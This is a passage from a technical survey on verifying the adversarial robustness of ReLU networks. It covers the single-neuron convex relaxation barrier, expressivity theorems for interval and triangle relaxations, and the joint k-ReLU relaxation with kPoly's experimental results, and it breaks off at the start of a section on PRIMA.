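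PGD is the bigger worry, because the true distortion could be anywhere between its figure and LP-ALL's. If PGD missed many closer adversarial examples, some of the gap would come from the attack, not the relaxation. The paper doesn't compute exact distortions for the convolutional networks, so the gap of 1.5 to 5 times is only an upper bound on the relaxation's looseness.

The robust-error experiment does not have this problem, because it lets us compare what two verifiers proved. On ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the mixed-integer verifier left 34.37% of the images unproved and LP-ALL left 61.59%. The triangles therefore failed to verify at least 27% of all test images even though those images are robust. This result does not depend on how good PGD is. The mixed-integer runs timed out, but a longer time limit could only have raised the figure.

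The timeouts weaken the evidence from some of the other rows. For NOR-MLP-B at ε = 0.05, the exact error could be as high as 94.04%, which would be only about 4 points below LP-ALL's 97.95%. The paper's results therefore don't show whether the relaxation was very loose or nearly exact in this case.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) later ran a faster semidefinite verifier on the same two networks, using 500 test images, in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. For NOR-MLP-B at ε = 0.05, the verifier proved that the robust error was at most 72.0%, while an LP over triangles gave a bound of 98.2%. For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, PGD gave a lower bound of 16.0% and the semidefinite verifier gave an upper bound of 20.8%, while the LP's upper bound was 66.8%. For ADV-MLP-B, then, the attack had been close to the true robust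 error, and nearly all of the gap between PGD and the LP came from the relaxation.

The networks in the robust-error experiment were also small, with 200 or 500 hidden neurons. Dathathri and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with about 10,000 and 20,000 neurons. On a PGD-trained digit classifier of the smaller size, at ε = 0.1, they proved 87.8% of the images robust, compared with 0.4% for the LP. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of the larger size, the figures were 32.8% and 2.2%. Their LP seems somewhat weaker than LP-ALL, judging by ADV-MLP-B, where it proved 33.2% and LP-ALL proved 38.41%, but a difference of that size would still leave the LP far below 87.8% on the digit classifier. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) likewise reports much looser bounds from an LP over triangles than from branch-and-bound on two PGD-trained networks.

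So the main empirical conclusion also holds on somewhat larger networks than the original ones. For networks not trained with verification in mind, solving the single-neuron relaxation to optimality still leaves most of the gap. These networks are all far smaller than modern ones, and the experiments don't establish how the gap grows with size.

The barrier that Salman and colleagues call "inherent" is inherent only in the framework. Li and colleagues note a separate limit on every fast method, which is that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to prove robustness out to a constant fraction of the true radius. This limit concerns the worst case, and the semidefinite results show that there is still plenty of room for improvement on particular networks. Salman and colleagues also concede that some applications may not need tight bounds, and that the barrier need not matter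 if training can produce accurate networks on which loose relaxations work well.

### Three sources of looseness

An appendix to the paper lists three places where the relaxed problem loses precision, and suggests that improving on any of them might get past the barrier.

The first is the box, and in the example a and b fill only half of it. A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing something larger than one ReLU over a region smaller than the box. It can relax several neurons at once, as the inequality 2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2 does, or one ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Salman and colleagues point to existing work of the second kind, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) turned that idea into verifiers that beat LP-ALL's relaxation without considering neurons jointly.

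The second source is recursion, by which an error in one layer widens the triangles in the next. Comparing LP-LAST with LP-ALL gives some idea of how much this matters, since only LP-ALL computes the intermediate bounds with LPs. Those tighter bounds increased the provable radius by 30% on the ADV network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, but the search detected no difference on one with two hidden layers of 100. Tighter intermediate bounds from any source outside the framework would help, especially for deep networks.

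Recursion can't be the whole explanation, though. ADV-MLP-A has a single hidden layer, whose weighted sums are linear functions of the pixels. Interval arithmetic gives their exact ranges, so these bounds pass on no error. LP-ALL still left 60.14% of the images unproved, about twice the mixed-integer verifier's 30.81%.

The third source is the unstable neuron, and its remedy is branch-and-bound. This source overlaps with the first, since one can attribute the error in the example (p = 1 instead of 0) equally well to the box or to the first neuron's triangle, and either remedy removes it.

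The choice of neuron to split matters. If the second neuron is on, q = b and the triangle for p gives

f ≤ 1 + a/2 + 2b = 1 + (5/2)x₁ − (3/2)x₂ ≤ 5,

which is no improvement. Splitting on the first neuron works at once. If it is on, then p = a and f ≤ a + 2 + b = 2 + 2x₁ ≤ 4. If it is off, then p = 0 and f ≤ 2 + b ≤ 4. Two cases prove the property, where the interval bounds needed three and the full table has four.

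## Which functions single-neuron relaxations can bound exactly

The 2019 measurements were made on particular trained networks, but many different networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one of them and loose on another. Take the ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. Both of these networks compute it:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
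- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2] the ramp's true range is [0, 1]. In the first network, interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so the output lies in [−1, 2]. In the second, 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU turns this into [0, 1], which is exact. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) make the same point in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, using this ramp and another pair of networks.

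So a loose bound on one network doesn't rule out a tighter bound on another network that computes the same function. If such a network always existed, the barrier would come from the networks that training happens to find.

### Two definitions

A relaxation exactly bounds a network on a box of inputs if the lowest and highest outputs it allows are the network's true minimum and maximum on that box. ReLU networks can express a function under a relaxation if some finite ReLU network computes the function throughout its domain and the relaxation exactly bounds that network on every box in the domain. Both definitions come from *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which uses "precise" for "exact".

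The words "every box" matter because exact bounds on a single box are easy to arrange. If a network's true range on one box is [m, M], two more ReLUs can clip the output to that range. This doesn't change the output anywhere on the box, and it makes even interval arithmetic exact there. But finding m and M already requires solving the verification problem, and the clipping may not help at all on a smaller box.

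### Approximately, intervals are enough

If the second network only has to come close to the function, it always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any tolerance δ > 0. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that there is a ReLU network n whose interval bounds [L, U] satisfy

[min f + δ, max f − δ] ⊆ [L, U] ⊆ [min f − δ, max f + δ]

on every box in the set, where the minimum and maximum are those of f on that box. A box may be a single point, so n itself is within δ of f everywhere.

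The proof cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Each network adds up "bumps" and clips the sum at 1. A bump equals 1 on one rectangle of a fine grid and drops to 0 before the next grid points. The clipping keeps the network's interval bounds within [0, 1], so no slice can contribute an error greater than its height. On a given box, slices well below the minimum of f contribute exactly 1, and those well above the maximum contribute exactly 0. The slices in between range from 0 to 1, so the bounds [0, 1] are exact for them. Errors can therefore come only from slices near the minimum and maximum, at most two at each.

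The paper illustrates this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], cut into five slices of height 0.8, so δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], the true range of f is [−2, 2], and the interval bounds for the network n are [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is sound even though it is below the maximum of f, because it bounds n, which only approximates f.

Suppose a complete verifier has proved a trained network robust with some margin to spare. By the theorem, another network has nearly the same outputs, and even interval arithmetic can prove it robust. In this sense, the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured is a property of the networks and not of the functions they compute. But the theorem gives no way to train such a network, and the one constructed in the proof would be too large to build for images, because the number of grid rectangles grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Interval Universal Approximation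 for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem from ReLU to a wider class of activation functions.

### Exactly, intervals fail when a function turns back

Exactness is a much stricter requirement, and interval arithmetic already fails to meet it for |x|. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that if a ReLU network has the same output v at several inputs, then the smallest box around those inputs has another box strictly inside it on which the network's interval bounds include v.

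Any network for |x| outputs 1 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, there is then an interval strictly inside [−1, 1] whose output bounds include 1, although |x| is less than 1 throughout it. For example, interval arithmetic on the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the bounds [0, 1.2] for inputs in [−0.6, 0.6]. The proof goes through the network one operation at a time, and addition is the clearest case. If several pairs of numbers have the same sum v, the centre of the smallest box around those pairs also has the sum v. The bounds from interval arithmetic can therefore include v even when the box they are computed from excludes the original pairs.

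The theorem has a consequence for a dataset of three points, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. If a network classifies each point robustly at every radius below 1, it is positive on (−1, 1) and negative just outside, so by continuity it equals 0 at −1 and 1. By the theorem, interval arithmetic then gives bounds that include 0 on some interval inside (−1, 1), so it cannot prove that the network is positive there. Such networks do exist, even with only one hidden layer.

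Mirman and colleagues present this as an explanation of why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. It seems a weak one, since the result depends on radii that go right up to the point where the regions touch. Fix the radius at 0.99 instead, and the approximation theorem supplies a network that intervals prove robust at all three points. (Apply it with δ = 1/2 to a continuous function that equals 1 on the middle region and −1 on the outer two.)

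Their other impossibility result allows gaps between the regions but covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must be robust at radius α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more, interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any such network, however wide. At α = 1/2, the limit applies from nine points on, even though neighbouring regions are one unit apart. Deeper networks can avoid this limit, again by the approximation theorem.

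### Tighter relaxations with one input

The function |x| is also a good test of what the other relaxations add. On [−1, 1] its true range is [0, 1], and two networks for it give these bounds:

| Relaxation | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | −x + 2ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Bound propagation with lower line y ≥ 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Triangle | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Baader, Müller and colleagues worked out the general pattern for continuous piecewise linear functions, the only functions that ReLU networks compute. In the next table, "yes" means that ReLU networks can express every function in the class under the relaxation, and "no" means that there is at least one they cannot express. The "yes" entries for DeepPoly are for versions that use the same lower line, y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, for every neuron.

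| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | Several inputs, monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |

Monotone functions are easy because all their parts can peak together. An increasing function is a sum of increasing steps, each of which rises from 0 to some height β between two points x₀ and x₁ and is flat elsewhere. Two nested ReLUs produce such a step:

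β − ReLU(β − β/(x₁ − x₀) · ReLU(x − x₀)).

On any interval, every step is lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' separate bounds gives the exact bounds on their sum.

The triangle relaxation can exactly bound a convex piecewise linear function on an interval [l, u] when the function is written as a linear term plus a sum of terms γᵢReLU(±(x − xᵢ)), with a positive weight γᵢ for each point xᵢ where the slope changes. The upper line of each term passes through the term's values at l and u, so adding these lines to the linear term gives a line through the function's own values at l and u. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound is also exact because the two lower inequalities for each neuron together follow the ReLU exactly. Adding up the terms' separate maxima can overshoot, because a convex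 function can fall and then rise, and its terms may peak at opposite ends. The triangle avoids this by keeping the bounds on each term linked to x.

This works whichever sign each term has. With k changes of slope, the triangle is exact on 2ᵏ different networks of this form. With the single lower line y ≥ 0, the signs matter, and if the linear term is left out, exactly one network of this form has exact bounds. For example, the lower bound for the second |x| network is not exact, because replacing the ReLU with 0 leaves the term −x, which goes down to −1. Always using y ≥ z instead does not change which functions are expressible, because ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x), and rewriting every neuron this way swaps the two lower lines.

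For one-input functions that are neither monotone nor convex, the paper settles the question only for intervals and for joint relaxations of a whole layer. Under these joint relaxations, a network with one hidden layer can express all such functions.

### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, the triangle fails on a very simple function. The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), is convex and never decreases when an input increases. Finding its exact range on a box takes two evaluations, one with both inputs at their lower limits and one with both at their upper limits. A single ReLU is enough to compute it:

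f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

On [0, 1]² the true range is [0, 1]. The weighted sum z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line is y ≤ (z + 1)/2, and

f ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2.

The lower inequalities give f ≥ x₂ and f ≥ x₁, so the lower bound of 0 is exact. The upper bound is 1.5 where the truth is 1. (Intervals give 2.)

The bound of 1.5 occurs at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the triangle allows the ReLU to output 1/2 instead of 0. As in the example network, this value mixes in the case z = 1, which cannot occur at this point because it requires x₂ = 0. Including x₂ in the relaxation of this neuron lowers the bound to 1.

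Writing the function more symmetrically, as (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)/2 + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)/2, gives 1.5 again. Clipping looks more promising. On the unit square, the network

1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

also computes the maximum, and the triangle bounds it exactly by [0, 1]. But on the smaller box [0, 1/2]² the outer ReLU is always on and clips nothing. The upper bound there is 0.75, and the truth is 0.5.

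### Why no network for the maximum works

Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has such a box, whatever its depth and even with skip connections. They did this by examining a small region around the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the function has its kink.

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. At all but finitely many points of the diagonal, the only boundary nearby is therefore the diagonal itself. Choose such a point (c, c) and a small box around it. The relaxation's pre-activation bounds approach the exact ones as the box shrinks, so if the box is small enough, every neuron that is still unstable has a weighted sum that depends only on z = x₁ − x₂ and is 0 when z is 0.

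2. Inside this box the network collapses. A neuron in a later layer computes something of the form ReLU(γz + αReLU(z)). As a function of z this has one kink, at 0, so it equals γ′z + α′ReLU(z) for some other constants γ′ and α′. Repeating this layer by layer reduces the whole network to b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + αReLU(x₁ − x₂).

3. The collapse never loosens the triangle's bounds. The triangle of the merged expression is the convex hull of its graph over z, and any convex relaxation of the original neurons must contain that hull. If the triangle bounded the original network exactly, it would therefore bound the collapsed one exactly too.

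4. The remaining constants are forced. The output has to be x₂ on one side of the diagonal and x₁ on the other, which gives b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1. This is the one-neuron network again. If the box extends a distance r from (c, c) in each direction, z ranges over [−2r, 2r], and at z = 0 the triangle allows the ReLU to output r. At the corner (c + r, c + r) the relaxed output is c + 2r, and the true maximum is c + r.

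Intervals, CROWN and DeepPoly are never tighter than the triangle, so the result applies to them as well.

The triangle is exact for some functions of several inputs, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂). But the argument also applies to f = p + 2q, the function computed by the example network from earlier sections. Near the input (1/2, −1/2), the network's second neuron is always on, so f = 2(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and any other network for f reduces to the same expression on a small enough box. If that box has half-width r, the triangle's upper bound is too high by r. Rewriting the example network therefore cannot make the triangle exact on every box.

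### Approximation without exactness

The theorems are compatible, even though for any δ there is also a network for the maximum that intervals bound to within δ. The proof finds an error of r, the half-width of a box small enough for the network to look simple inside it. A larger network can have more kinks near the diagonal, which makes these boxes smaller and so reduces the forced errors. The errors could disappear only in a network of infinite size, and Baader and colleagues note that the approximation results need widths that go to infinity as the error goes to 0.

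Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that something similar happens when a verifier splits the input set and uses intervals on each part. Take the network x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), whose maximum on the unit square is 1. However finely the verifier divides the square, one part contains a box [p, 1] × [q, 1] with p and q below 1. On this box x₁ can be as high as 1 and x₂ − x₁ as high as 1 − p, so the interval bound is 2 − p. Finer splitting can bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1, but no finite number of parts makes it exactly 1.

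We can therefore infer little from the impossibility results about the size of the gap on a trained network. The error they prove unavoidable for the maximum is at most the half-width of a small box, whereas the triangle relaxation failed to verify a large share of the robust images for ADV-MLP-B. That loss of precision comes from the weights that training produced, and the approximation theorem shows that other weights could avoid most of it.

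The proof also depends on real arithmetic, because it needs arbitrarily small boxes. A computer has only finitely many floating-point numbers, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that exact bounds are then possible. For any target function, including discontinuous functions and the maximum of two inputs, they construct a floating-point ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in [−1, 1]ᵈ are exactly the minimum and maximum of the rounded function. The result holds for nearly all number formats in use, and even for networks whose activation function is the identity. Over the real numbers, such networks can compute only linear functions plus a constant, but in floating point the rounding of each sum and product is nonlinear.

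## Relaxing k ReLUs jointly: the k-ReLU framework

The approximation theorems rely on replacing one network with another, but a verifier must analyze the network it is given, so a tighter bound requires a tighter relaxation. With the triangle relaxations, the bound on the example network is no tighter than 5 because none of their inequalities involves both neurons.

Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, a framework that takes k ReLUs of a layer at a time and computes the convex hull of all their inputs and outputs together. For k = 1, this is the triangle relaxation. Taking all n unstable neurons of a layer at once would give the best convex relaxation of that layer, but it requires going through 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The framework therefore works with small groups, usually of two or three neurons.

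### One inequality for two neurons

In the example, a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b are all at most 2, which is the same as |a| + |b| ≤ 2. These inequalities define the diamond that a and b fill. In the LP over triangles, they limit only the weighted sums, not the outputs.

One identity carries it over to the outputs. For any number z,

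2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|,

since the left side is 2z − z = z when z is positive and 0 − z = −z when z is negative. In the real network, then, |a| = 2p − a and |b| = 2q − b, and |a| + |b| ≤ 2 becomes

2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2.

This is linear, so an LP can include it, and it lowers the bound to 4:

f = p + 2q = (2p + 2q − a − b) + b − (p − a) ≤ 2 + 2 − 0 = 4.

The term in the first brackets is at most 2 by the new inequality, b is at most 2, and p − a is at least 0 by one of the triangle's lower lines. The bound now equals the true maximum.

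To see what changed, let s and t be the amounts by which a relaxed point overstates the two outputs, so that p = ReLU(a) + s and q = ReLU(b) + t. The triangles limit the two errors separately:

s ≤ 1 − |a|/2,  t ≤ 1 − |b|/2.

The joint inequality limits their sum:

s + t ≤ 1 − (|a| + |b|)/2.

At the point that produced the bound of 5, where a = 0 and b = 2, the first triangle allows s = 1, while the joint inequality allows no error. The joint inequality also allows no error anywhere else on the edge of the diamond, which corresponds to the edge of the input square. In the centre, where a = b = 0, the triangles allow an error of 1 in each output, while the joint inequality allows a total error of 1. Over the whole diamond, the triangles enclose a four-dimensional volume of 10/3, and the joint inequality reduces this to 2/3.

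### From a group of neurons to its inequalities

The identity gives a quick answer here because the bounds are symmetric, but the general method computes a convex hull. kPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built on the framework, processes the layers in order. At each layer, it starts from DeepPoly's linear bounds on all values up to and including that layer's weighted sums. These bounds define a convex set S.

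1. kPoly sorts the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles and puts those with the largest areas together, k to a group. Every neuron belongs to exactly one group.
2. For each group, it computes an upper bound on every sum c₁z₁ + … + cₖzₖ of the group's weighted sums in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is not 0. There are 3ᵏ − 1 such sums. Those with a single nonzero coefficient give the ordinary pre-activation bounds, and the rest link the neurons. Call the region that all these inequalities define P.
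3. It cuts P into 2ᵏ cases, one for each combination of on and off. Within a case, every output is either 0 or equal to its weighted sum.
4. It computes the convex hull of all the cases together, in the 2k dimensions of the group's inputs and outputs. A software library first lists the corners of each case, then finds the inequalities that enclose all the corners.
5. It adds the inequalities from every group to an LP and uses this to minimize and maximize the weighted sums of the next layer. The narrower pre-activation bounds shrink DeepPoly's own relaxation of that layer.

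kPoly first tries to prove the property with DeepPoly alone, and solves an LP with the joint inequalities only if that fails. On convolutional networks, it skips the refinement in step 5 and keeps DeepPoly's pre-activation bounds.

For the example network with k = 2, step 2 gives eight inequalities: two bounds on a, two on b, and the four that define the diamond. (The paper's text misprints one of these four, with −2 in place of 2.) Step 3 cuts the diamond along its diagonals into four triangles. These have only five different corners, which in the order (a, b, p, q) are

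(2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0).

Give the first four the weights p/2, q/2, (p − a)/2 and (q − b)/2, and give the last one the remainder, 1 − (2p + 2q − a − b)/2. The weighted sum of the corners is then always (a, b, p, q). It is an average exactly when no weight is negative, so the hull consists of the points that satisfy

p ≥ 0,  q ≥ 0,  p ≥ a,  q ≥ b,  2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2.

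These five inequalities describe the hull completely. The triangles' upper lines follow from them. For example, adding q ≥ 0 and q ≥ b gives 2q − b ≥ 0, which leaves 2p − a ≤ 2. An LP with these inequalities finds the exact maximum of every linear function of p and q on the input square, including f.

Ideally, P would be the exact set of values that S allows for the group's weighted sums, but computing this projection takes too much computation. Singh and colleagues chose the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 because these gave the tightest results in their experiments. This choice loses no precision in the example, because a + b and a − b are twice the inputs. If the layer instead computed a = 2x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁, the strongest constraint linking the two would be −1 ≤ a − 2b ≤ 1, which kPoly would leave out because the coefficient of b is −2. Roth points out that bounding such a sum is the same as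 adding a neuron to the layer to compute it and bounding that neuron. He leaves open whether there is a best set of coefficients.

### When the joint relaxation is strictly tighter

If a layer's weighted sums fill a box, grouping its neurons does not tighten the relaxation. Singh and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that if P is strictly smaller than the box of pre-activation bounds for at least one group, k-ReLU gives a strictly smaller relaxed set than the triangle relaxation.

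The proof shows this only for the hull of the group. A smaller starting region makes each of the 2ᵏ cases smaller or leaves it unchanged, and the same is true of the hull. But the relaxed set is the intersection of the hulls with S, and the strict inclusion can be lost in that intersection, which the proof does not cover. For example, suppose a and b range over [−2, 2], and S also requires a + b ≥ 0, but the verifier only finds a + b ≥ −3. P then lacks one corner of the box, but at every point of S the hull over P allows the same outputs as the triangles. The exception requires a P much looser than S, so it probably matters little in practice.

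A strictly smaller set also doesn't always give a tighter bound on a particular output. If the example network's output were p − q, the triangles would already give the exact maximum of 2.

### Groups of more than three

The work per group grows quickly with k:

| k | Sums to bound | On/off cases | Dimensions of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
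| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 |

kPoly computes the exact hull over P only for k = 2 and k = 3. For a larger group it takes every subset of l neurons, computes the hull of each subset, and keeps all the resulting inequalities. With k = 5 and l = 3, this means ten hulls in six dimensions instead of one in ten dimensions.

The approximation misses inequalities that need four or five neurons at once, but it is tighter than splitting the five neurons into separate groups of three and two. The overlapping subsets cover all ten pairs of neurons, while the separate groups would cover only four.

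### What kPoly proved

The first measurement compares the output bounds for one L-infinity ball of radius 0.015 on a digit classifier called 9 × 200, which has 200 neurons per hidden layer. The network outputs ten scores, so the bounds form a ten-dimensional box. The box's volume was about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ for k = 1, 5.1 × 10⁷ for k = 2 and 3.0 × 10⁵ for k = 3.

Volumes in ten dimensions exaggerate the difference. The tenth root of the volume gives a typical width for a single score, which is about 29 for k = 1, 5.9 for k = 2 and 3.5 for k = 3. So relaxing the neurons in pairs made the bounds about five times narrower, and relaxing them in triples narrowed the bounds by a further factor of 1.7.

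Singh and colleagues then ran kPoly on the first 1,000 test images for each of nine networks, leaving out images the network misclassified. They compared it with DeepPoly and with RefineZono, an earlier verifier that refines DeepZ's bounds with LP and mixed-integer solvers. The table gives the number of images each verifier proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column gives an upper bound on the number any verifier could prove robust, taken from *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers. DiffAI trains a network to have tight bounds, and "Wong–Kolter" means training on the bound from Wong and Kolter's backward pass.

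| Network | Training | ε | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) | 842 |
| Digits, 9 × 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) | 820 |
| Digits, 6 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) | 901 |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) | 911 |
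| Digits, ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) | – |
| Digits, ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Wong–Kolter | 8/255 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) | 290 |

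(The 6 × and 9 × networks actually have five and eight hidden layers, as Müller and colleagues note.)

kPoly proved the most images on every network, and was faster than RefineZono on all but the ResNet. On the 6 × 200 network it proved nearly twice as many images as DeepPoly, though it took several hundred times as long.

Some of this gain comes from techniques other than relaxing neurons jointly. On the four fully connected networks, kPoly, unlike DeepPoly, also refines the pre-activation bounds with an LP and, for the second ReLU layer, uses the exact mixed-integer encoding.

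A cleaner comparison uses the first 100 images for the digit network ConvSmall, where kPoly does no such refinement. kPoly verified 20 of them with k = 1 and 35 with joint inequalities. The k = 1 run took 9 seconds per image on average, compared with 477 seconds for kPoly on the full set. This run takes its pre-activation bounds from DeepPoly and solves LPs only at the end, so it resembles LP-LAST more than LP-ALL, the actual limit for single-neuron relaxations. Singh and colleagues nevertheless treat it as equivalent to the method of Salman and colleagues. The experiment shows that joint inequalities help when everything else is equal, but not how many of the 35 images LP-ALL would have verified.

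### The objection about robustly trained networks

The largest gains are all on networks with ordinary training. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published alongside the paper in 2019, one reviewer objected that people usually want to verify networks that are already fairly robust. The reviewer found that the shares of images proved robust on such networks in the submitted version (45% on digits at ε = 0.3 and 23% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03) were far below those in related work.

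In their reply, published by NeurIPS, Singh and colleagues blamed the choice of networks and reported new runs on 100 images per network. kPoly proved robustness for 93% of images on a DiffAI-trained ConvBig for digits at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, it did so for 35% on a ConvSmall and 26% on a ResNet, both from Wong and Kolter's work. The reviewer kept the same score because 100 of the 10,000 test images were too few to support much of a conclusion. In its final assessment, NeurIPS called the paper borderline, described its gain on robust networks as "marginal", and criticized its notation.

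The published results, on 1,000 images, support the objection. On the ResNet, kPoly verified 245 images and DeepPoly alone verified 243, so DeepPoly probably accounts for almost all of the 26% in the reply. On the other three robustly trained networks, kPoly verified 25, 40 and 38 more images than DeepPoly.

Müller and colleagues later explained that robust training makes networks easier to verify, which leaves less room for a better relaxation to help, but also makes them less accurate. The DiffAI-trained ConvBig, for instance, classifies 929 of the 1,000 digits correctly, the fewest of any digit network in the table. Müller and colleagues therefore consider normally trained networks both harder to verify and more relevant.

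According to the upper bounds in the table, DeepPoly left at most 93 provable images unproved on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig, and kPoly proved 25 of them, or 27%. The share was 33% and 20% on the two PGD-trained networks and 4% on the ResNet. It ranged from 29% to 46% on the fully connected networks with ordinary training, with some help from the mixed-integer encoding. Much of the difference in raw counts is therefore due to how many provable images DeepPoly left, but kPoly also proved a smaller share of them on most of the robustly trained networks.

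### Limits

The most obvious limit is the time it takes to compute each hull. Müller and colleagues report that for k = 4 the standard computation takes several minutes for a single group, which restricts both the number and the size of the groups. Their own method approximates the hull much faster. Solving the LPs adds to the running time. In their reply to the reviewers, Singh and colleagues said that the LPs are easier on robustly trained networks, pointing out that kPoly ran faster on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig than on the digit network ConvSmall, which is about a tenth of its size. Part of the reason must be that kPoly solves no final LP for images that DeepPoly settles alone, and there were 711 of these for ConvBig and only 158 for ConvSmall. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes the overhead of joint bounds for all neurons as significant,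 and computes them only for a small subset.

The groups also miss most of the dependence in a layer. With 200 unstable neurons there are 19,900 pairs, and separate groups of three cover about 1% of them. Triangle area is a poor guide to which pairs matter, because it depends only on each neuron's own bounds. Two neurons with large triangles may have unrelated inputs, and relaxing them together then gains nothing. One reviewer called the choice of groups arbitrary, and the experiments suggest that it makes little difference. Of the 100 ConvSmall images, 34 were proved with random groups and 35 with groups sorted by area. In a separate test on the 6 × 100 network with k = 2, sorting by area gave narrower bounds than random groups in most cases. Roth lists how best to group neurons as another open question.

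Singh and colleagues had to choose the grouping and several other settings for each network. They used k = 3 for the 6 × 100 network and k = 2 for the other fully connected ones. On both ConvBig networks, they kept plain triangles in the first three ReLU layers and used k = 5 with l = 3 in the rest. On the remaining three networks, they kept triangles in the first layer and adapted k so that the total number of three-neuron hulls did not exceed 500. The reply to reviewers for *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which NeurIPS published, accepts that kPoly gets past the triangle barrier but describes its greater dependence on such settings as a drawback.

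The last limit is that k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, so in a layer with one unstable neuron it is the same as the triangle relaxation, whatever k is. Mao and colleagues demonstrate this with the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1]. A second neuron carries x₂ through the ReLU layer, but x₂ is never negative, so that neuron is always active and k-ReLU leaves it out. The upper bound therefore stays at 1.5, as with the triangle relaxation.

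The example network has the same problem on a smaller input box. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between −0.6 and −0.4, then b is always positive and only the first neuron is unstable. The true maximum of f is 2.4, while k-ReLU and the triangle both give 2.5. Joint relaxation was exact on the whole square but is inexact on this smaller box, because the inequality that limited p needed a second unstable neuron. The dependence between a and b could still tighten the bound, since both are computed from the same two inputs. Mao and colleagues analyse a stronger relaxation whose inequalities may also include the weighted sums of stable neurons. For the maximum of two inputs, it gives the exact bound of 1 while relaxing only one ReLU.

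## Approximating the joint convex hull: PRIMA and its successors

Computing exact convex hulls is so slow that kPoly can handle only a few small groups of neurons. PRIMA, a verifier by Müller and colleagues, computes a slightly larger hull instead. This takes less than 50 milliseconds for four neurons, compared with several minutes for the exact hull, so PRIMA can relax many overlapping groups. It verified more images than kPoly on all nine networks that Singh and colleagues had tested.

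### Why exact hulls take so long

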